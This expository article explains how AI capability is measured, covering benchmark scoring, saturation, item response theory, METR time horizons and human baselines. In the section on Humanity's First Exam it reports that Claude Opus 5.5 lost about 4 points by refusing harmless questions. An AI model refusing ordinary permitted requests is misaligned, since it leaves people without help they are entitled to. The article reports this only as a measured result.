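# How progress in AI capability is measured against earlier systems and against human generality and adaptability

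## What does a benchmark measure?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a thousand arithmetic problems or several hundred questions about pictures, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use the scores to compare a new system with earlier systems and with human beings, who can do a very wide range of things and learn new ones quickly. A system may improve greatly on earlier systems but come only a little closer to human breadth and adaptability. Much of the disagreement about how close AI has come to general intelligence, meaning intelligence as broad and flexible as a person's, comes from people having different comparisons in mind.

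In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet lists other ways to judge a system: human judges can rate its behaviour, experts can inspect its code, or it can compete against people or other machines. He argues that benchmarks have driven more of the field's progress because everyone faces the same test and anyone can rerun it cheaply.

### From prompt to score

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short prompts on elementary matters such as counting, sorting and reading signs. One prompt consists of a picture of coffee mugs and the question of how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is 4.

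The prompt reaches a model through a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use during a test. Here the model gets the question and the uncropped image. It gets no other instructions, cannot search the web or run code, and has one turn to reply. The harness sends the same prompt six times because the model's answers may vary. A second model, the judge, compares each final answer with the reference answer and returns a yes or a no. An empty reply counts as wrong. Judges can also make mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues had another company's model audit the answers marked wrong, it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right.

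There are several ways to combine six verdicts into a score. Suppose that five of the replies are "4", which is correct, and one is "5". Average accuracy is then five sixths, or 83%. A more generous score is the chance that at least one of four replies drawn at random from the six is right, which here is 100% because only one reply is wrong. A stricter score is the chance that all four are right. Of the 15 ways to draw four replies from six, 5 leave out the wrong one, so this score is 33%.

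The scoring rule also changes how models compare. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four close variants, and their main measure is the chance that a model gets four sampled answers right on every variant in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has an average accuracy of 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Under the family rule, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. About 4 points of that larger gap come from Claude refusing to answer harmless questions, which counts as failure.

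The coffee-mug prompt is one of 112 that the researchers published. They keep the other 432 from developers so that systems cannot be trained on them. Test tasks withheld in this way are called a held-out set. Without one, a model might answer "4" because its training data contained the answer, a problem known as contamination.

The last part is the human baseline, the performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Four people attempted one prompt from each family, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The figure was 80.3% before the researchers discarded every family whose test prompt fewer than three of the four people solved and made other checks. They also kept only prompts on which at least one of several existing models had failed. The human and machine scores therefore do not show performance on a fair sample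 of everyday questions.

Reports of headline scores seldom describe the harness, yet it can matter as much as the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, put the same multiple-choice science questions to several models in two common formats. Switching formats raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 46. These are small, old models, and current ones may well be less sensitive to format, but a score is still hard to interpret without a description of its harness.

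### Deep Blue and the difference between skill and ability

In May 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. According to IBM's own history of the project, *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions. The result seemed to matter well beyond chess. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, Murray Campbell, who helped build the machine, said chess made sense as "a measuring stick" for AI because it requires strategy, foresight and logic.

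Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov showed clear progress over earlier chess machines. According to IBM, a 1962 program evaluated 1,100 positions per second. Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searched about 700,000 per second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million per second for the longer searches in the 1997 match. The previous version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996.

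But Deep Blue could only play chess, because its chips and its method of scoring positions were designed for that game. It ran on 480 purpose-built chips. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits, which Campbell and colleagues call "a silicon chessboard". Another part of the chip scored positions by more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king or the structure of the pawns. The team spent most of the time between the two matches designing and tuning this scoring.

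The two matches also show that Kasparov adapted to his opponent himself, while Deep Blue relied on engineers to adapt it. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the players were level after four games in 1996. Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. For the rematch, the team made the weight of each feature adjustable and changed the weights between games.

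Chollet's paper builds on this distinction between skill at a task and the ability to acquire skills. In people, skill is good evidence of that ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with faculties that would also help with many other things. A machine can reach the same skill because its builders put the knowledge in by hand or supplied enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that pairs each stored situation with the right action and handles a new situation by copying the action for the nearest stored one. Given enough examples, such a table could master any video game, but almost nothing in it would help with the next game.

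A long-standing complaint about this line of reasoning is that people move the goalposts. Scientific American's November 2025 article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess stood for thinking until a machine won, and then suddenly counted for less. This history is fair, but dropping chess was not necessarily a mistake. Deep Blue's success showed that a machine can play superb chess without the general abilities that people bring to the game, so it would be odd to keep using chess to test for those abilities. The complaint has more force against anyone who rejects test after test without stating beforehand what result would count.

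### Two yardsticks

Comparing a new system with earlier ones shows whether it is better at given tasks, and by how much. It requires only that both systems take the same test under the same conditions. Under the strict family rule of *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, which is a clear improvement regardless of how people would score. The method stops working at saturation, when the top systems all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. It also doesn't measure how far a system is from a goal, since a system can be twice as good as its predecessor and still have most of the way to go.

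Comparing an AI system with humans shows how much of what people can do the system can also do, and whether it learns new things as fast as they do. Beating people at one task shows only that the system is better at that task. Because Deep Blue had surpassed the best human chess player, its match seemed to settle the whole comparison.

Even an average over many tasks can mislead, because a model that matches the human average may have very different strengths from people. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

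### Generality, adaptability and transfer

Comparing AI systems with humans involves several properties that are easy to confuse. Generality is the range of tasks a system performs well. Chollet uses the word for something more demanding, the human capacity to handle entirely new tasks. Adaptability is the ability to become good at an unfamiliar task with little experience of it.

A system can have breadth without adaptability. Fifty of Chollet's lookup tables, each built for a different video game, could be joined into one system that plays all fifty games well. An hour's practice at a fifty-first game would hardly help it, because it improves only by storing enough examples to cover nearly every situation in the game. Chollet objects on similar grounds to benchmarks that simply add more tasks. As long as developers know all the tasks in advance, they can prepare a system for each, so the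 longer benchmark still measures skill.

The reverse case is a robot built only to pass a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, which is to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The robot would need real adaptability to find the mugs and work out a coffee machine that neither it nor its builders had seen before. But it might be unable to fold a towel or answer a question, in which case it would have very little breadth.

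Transfer is using what was learned on one set of tasks to do better on another. A simple way to detect it is to let one of two identical learners practise one task, then give both a different task and see whether the practice helped. An ordinary held-out set does not test for transfer because it contains new examples of the same task. For instance, new photographs of cats and dogs can show whether a program has learned to tell them apart, but not whether it has learned anything useful for another task.

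OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, shows how narrow a high level of skill can be. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But, as Chollet points out, it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

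Transfer also makes adaptability harder to measure. A system that already has a lot of relevant knowledge will need little practice, so it may look quick to learn when it is mainly well prepared. A test of adaptability has to account for what the system knew before the test began.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI by separating the task a benchmark sets, the metric that scores it, and the phenomenon that the task and metric together are meant to represent.

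One example is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. The task is to answer such problems, the metric is whether the final number matches the correct answer, and the phenomenon being measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

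Scoring a model on whether it answers 6 can underestimate or overestimate its reasoning. A model may misread the question, or reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake, which happened so often in 2021 that Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator. Some solutions reached the right number through faulty reasoning, and the metric counted them as correct. A model may also remember the answer. Bean and colleagues note that scores dropped significantly when other researchers wrote new problems of the same type, and they think contamination is the likely cause.

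For a higher score to indicate more of an ability, the tasks have to be a reasonable sample of what the ability covers. Success on them also has to depend on the ability, with no easier way to get the answer, and failure has to come from lacking it. Changes that should not matter, such as new names in a word problem, should leave the score about the same. The score should also predict how the system does on other tasks that require the ability.

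Benchmark designers often don't argue for these points. Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with a team that included 29 expert reviewers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where a paper defined the ability it was testing, the definition was contested nearly half the time.

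Combining many benchmarks is one way to try to get around the faults of single ones. If scores on several mathematics tests correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity), the tests probably measure something mathematical in common. This check is weaker than it looks for language models, because larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests may rise together even if the tests have no specific ability in common. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the standard statistical methods, applied to a large public collection of scores, extract one dominant factor that appears to represent model size. Kearns obtained more interpretable estimates, and better predictions on unseen benchmarks, from a statistical model that treats size as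 a cause of abilities and scores as imperfect signs of them.

Chollet proposed a test of adaptability built from abstract visual puzzles, on the view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to this, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Test results are unlikely to settle that dispute, because it is about a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Evidence can help here, because if the puzzle scores measure quick learning in general, systems with higher scores should also need less practice on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like the puzzles.

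## How are new AI systems compared with earlier ones?

Most tests can only separate AI systems within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. They also note that the later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

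### How benchmarks wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is among 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, most of which developers report repeatedly or other researchers often cite. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. The second condition excludes benchmarks where the models all score around 20%, for example. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, since a new kind of model may later score well above the rest. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because models can all beat people on a test and still differ from each other.

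To measure saturation, the researchers divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the noise expected in that gap. They call the result R and calculate the saturation index as e^(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out. A test counts as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is 0.86. With the same scores on a 10,000-question test, it is 0.48, because a 3-point gap is less likely to be luck on a longer test.

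By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of 0.9 or more. The exact share depends heavily on how the index counts questions. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 counts as 20. With all 400 counted, the index in the example would drop from 0.86 to 0.05. When they counted every question in the real data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five from very low to very high. The index also measures only how close the top scores are to each other and treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be cases of stagnation.

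Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. That difference is too small to be statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The figure for newer benchmarks means that many tests are useful for less than two years.

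Keeping the test data secret did not seem to prevent saturation. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample had only 4 private benchmarks against 56 public ones, so only a very large effect could have shown up. The result is still plausible, because secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop developers from training for a familiar style of question, or models from getting better at the task. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of age from that of expert design.

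When a valid benchmark is saturated, with the best models all scoring near the top, those models have probably mastered the task. But scores can also level off because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI found that for many of the tasks models frequently failed, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

### Joining tests on one scale

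Because one benchmark covers only part of the range, researchers who want to follow progress over several years have to join several together. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, some harder than others. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Applied to whole benchmarks, it uses this formula:

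expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point.

An example with invented scores shows how the formula can compare two models that never took the same test. Both tests have a slope of 1, and test X has a difficulty of 0 by definition.

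| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 5 |

With a slope of 1, capability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). Model A's 50% on test X gives 0, so A's capability equals X's difficulty, which is 0. B's 88% on X gives ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, so B's capability is about 2. B's 12% on test Y gives about −2, so Y's difficulty is about 4. C's 73% on Y gives about 1, so C's capability is about 5. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 99% for C on X and about 2% for A on Y.

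The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had scored 5% on Y, the estimated difficulty of Y would have been about 5 and C's estimated capability about 6, even with the same result for C. Small differences affect the estimate more when scores are very low. A drop from 12% to 5% changes it by almost one unit, while a change of the same size around 50% changes it by about 0.3.

Real data have many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and they think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks somewhat. Another weakness is that many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

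### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI, several of whose staff co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. To qualify, a model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes a range of plausible values for each model. It doesn't factor in release dates or the computing power used for training.

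The slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. To rise from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so that jump on ARC-AGI corresponds to a much smaller gain in general capability, as the index measures it.

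The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention. In the example with tests X and Y, the predicted scores would stay the same if we added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and Epoch AI fixed the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences on the ECI can be compared, so a model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C. Epoch AI calls an ECI value taken alone "an abstract number", and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark.

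Such a scale does provide a long record. On Ho and colleagues' version, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line even though the fitting procedure had no information about dates. Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on training models in those subjects, where a computer can easily check the answers, so other abilities may not have accelerated in the same way.

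A single number per model also obscures specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The formula still predicted scores on most well-covered benchmarks fairly accurately, so one number is a usable summary of how models compare, however many distinct abilities it reflects.

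### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures progress in human working time, which is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this is a form of item response theory in which human time is an outside measure of difficulty.

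The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version used from January 2026, METR uses an expert's estimate because too few people succeeded or there was no valid timing.

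Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Human reviewers check attempts that look like cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length in the place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^slope)

For a system with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. The system's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Real curves can be shallower. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

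A system's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, some of which a system may always complete and others it may always fail. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if its parts are connected, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks.

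METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold per year. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold per year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest evaluations of public models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), date from November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update adds tasks expected to take people far longer than the earlier ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

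The update also includes weaker results on work that is harder to mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, and it is difficult to train a model on work that no program can mark.

METR's chart of time horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR doesn't draw that conclusion. It notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and come mainly from three technical fields. They also assume someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs much longer than an experienced colleague. METR found similar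 exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google give far shorter horizons for real research work.

### How firm are the figures?

The choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty METR has identified. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimates that this choice often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, so if the measured horizon is 12 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 6 to 24. The problem is worst for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours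 were unreliable. The new tasks in the November update extend the range, but adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The removed tasks include several about optimising machine-learning programs, which this model is particularly good at, and METR thinks this is a more likely explanation for the drop than contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the removed tasks.

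The estimate also depends on the fitted curve, which can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. As an experiment, METR's research note altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve flattens and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

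The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, some of the tasks rated longest are probably rated that way only because the people who tried them were unusually slow, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

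The rate of growth is better supported than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, the horizons of old and new models would all double, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error varied with the length of the task. This might happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

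### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

A steady doubling time suggests steady progress only if each doubling represents a similar gain. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and comparing it with the time the task takes people. For most task lengths, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. But it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 20 minutes were not much harder for AI systems than tasks that take 3.

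If all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were equally hard for a model, a tiny improvement, from 49% to 51% success on them, would move its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. On METR's chart this would look like almost four doublings. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version of the curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the simpler one on all 12 measures they used. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it changes the picture of early progress more than that of recent progress.

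Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Temperature does have such a unit, since one degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the scale. AI scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. On this view, nobody can tell from the shape of a chart whether progress is exponential or slowing down.

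Ho and colleagues' results support at least part of this argument. They compared their capability scale with METR's time horizons and found that a model's score on the scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon quite well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). According to their formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year on the capability scale corresponds to time horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year. Much the same progress is a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on the other. Neither shape is wrong, but a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" needs to specify what is growing. Time horizons measure the length of mostly technical tasks by how long they take humans.

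### Placing people on the scale

METR's time horizons use human time to measure the length of tasks, not how close a model is to human ability. METR's method does not calculate a horizon for the people who did the tasks, and their times come from successful attempts. A 12-hour horizon therefore shows how often a model completes tasks of that length, but not how often a professional would.

The method also assumes that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how difficult it is for AI systems. This holds for METR's software tasks overall. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases where it held less well: questions about videos and a broad range of economically relevant work. On the everyday prompts of *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of task that people found harder even tended to be easier for the models, so a time horizon for those prompts would mean very little.

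The ECI is fitted to the scores of AI models, so it doesn't measure how far they are from human ability either. Researchers could add people to such a scale by having them take the same benchmarks, but people might not fit at a single position on it. Suppose a group of people averaged 50% on test X from the earlier example and 95% on test Y. Their score on X would put their capability at 0, level with the weakest model, while their score on Y would put it near 7, well above the strongest. Whether the models appeared to be ahead of people or behind them would then depend on which tests the index included.

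## What does "human level" on a benchmark mean?

Suppose three people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets a different six right. On eight of the questions, two of the three are right, and on the other two, only one is. Their average score is 60%, and so is the best individual score. If they vote on each question, the majority is right 80% of the time. If they are scored as a panel, which gets credit for a question when at least one member is right, they score 100%. A model that scores 70% does better than any of the three people, but it is still below "human level" if that means the vote or the panel.

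Benchmarks calculate their human baselines in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* uses the average score of four people. METR times professionals on tasks and uses only their successful attempts. Other benchmarks use a majority vote, or count every problem that at least one person in a group solved. "Human level" can therefore refer to an ordinary person, an expert, the typical person among those who succeeded, or a whole group.

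### How test conditions change the human score

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much human scores depend on test conditions. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after seeing it.

People who got a brief glimpse before seeing the question were right 66.9% of the time. When they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time, their accuracy rose to 81.0%. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first human score but only 6 beat the second. On a subset of questions that originally had up to five answer options, restoring those options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

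Readers of a benchmark report can seldom tell the conditions under which people were tested. Of the 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind that Kang and colleagues examined, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one report included a time limit.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and letting people look as long as they want, since this is closest to how models take the test. They don't treat the result as the limit of human ability. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, their participants scored 60.6% this way, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two tests differed in several ways, but much of the gap probably arose because the participants saw each image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not zoom in.

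### "Superhuman" scores on SuperGLUE

People and machines took SuperGLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding, under different conditions. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that systems based on Google's language model BERT scored nearly 20 points below people. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the leaderboard, and many people described the best systems as superhuman.

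*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from. In seven of the ten tests, people had answered only some of the questions the machines answered. The smallest share was 3%, or 100 of 3,245 questions. Most of the human scores were based on majority votes, but one was an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect the low rates hurt performance.

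The answer keys also contained mistakes. One question asks which factors change the motion of a moving object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as wrong. Careful reading doesn't help a person answer such a question, but a machine trained on many examples from the same source may pick up patterns in the key that are unrelated to understanding.

There is some evidence that this happened on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When other researchers kept only the questions on which five people all agreed, the gap between humans and systems widened by more than 3 points on average. On some tests, the systems did worse on these clear questions than on the full set, which is hard to explain if they were answering by understanding the text.

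Most of these faults favoured the machines, though majority voting probably raised the human scores above a typical person's. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance had no proper basis. They add that, for the same reasons, nobody could show that people were still better.

### When did AI pass people on ARC-AGI-2?

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's proposal for measuring adaptability. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human figure for the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

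The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, ran a much larger study for the second version. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe 407 participants who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each task they solved. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least two people solved at least part of within two attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports the result under the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2" and says that about nine or ten people tried each task on average.

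That 100% is a panel score, but *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) reported a human average of 60% at the benchmark's launch in March 2025. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues for a lower figure on the 120 tasks that ARC Prize uses to rank AI models. According to a chart in the technical report, an average of about 4.8 people solved each of these tasks, which is a success rate of 53% if nine people tried each task or 48% if ten did.

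| Human score | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part | Chollet and colleagues |
| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by task | Chollet and colleagues |
| 66% | Successful attempts at single test grids | Chollet and colleagues |
| 60% | Average reported at launch | Johnivan |
| 53% or less | Estimated average on the 120 ranking tasks | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |

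The 75% is probably so high because it includes the large public training set, which is easier. The 53% estimate is rough because it combines a chart for one set of tasks with the average number of testers for all tasks. It may also understate what people can do, because testers had 90 minutes and were paid $5 for each success, so they could earn the most by skipping hard tasks, and the study counted any task they viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. The selection rule has the opposite effect, because it removed the tasks that people found hardest.

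If human level means the average participant, AI reached it around the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro passed 50%. By December 2026, AI had reached human level whichever average was used. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% on the public competition leaderboard, with an open model that ran on four graphics processors without internet access. If human level means the panel's 100%, an AI system can match it but not exceed it. The LessWrong post says that probably no single person would score 100% on the 120 ranking tasks.

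### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out how each game works and how to win it from the effects of their moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the number as 486. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. They got the same information as the AI systems, and ARC Prize didn't tell them that the study was related to AI.

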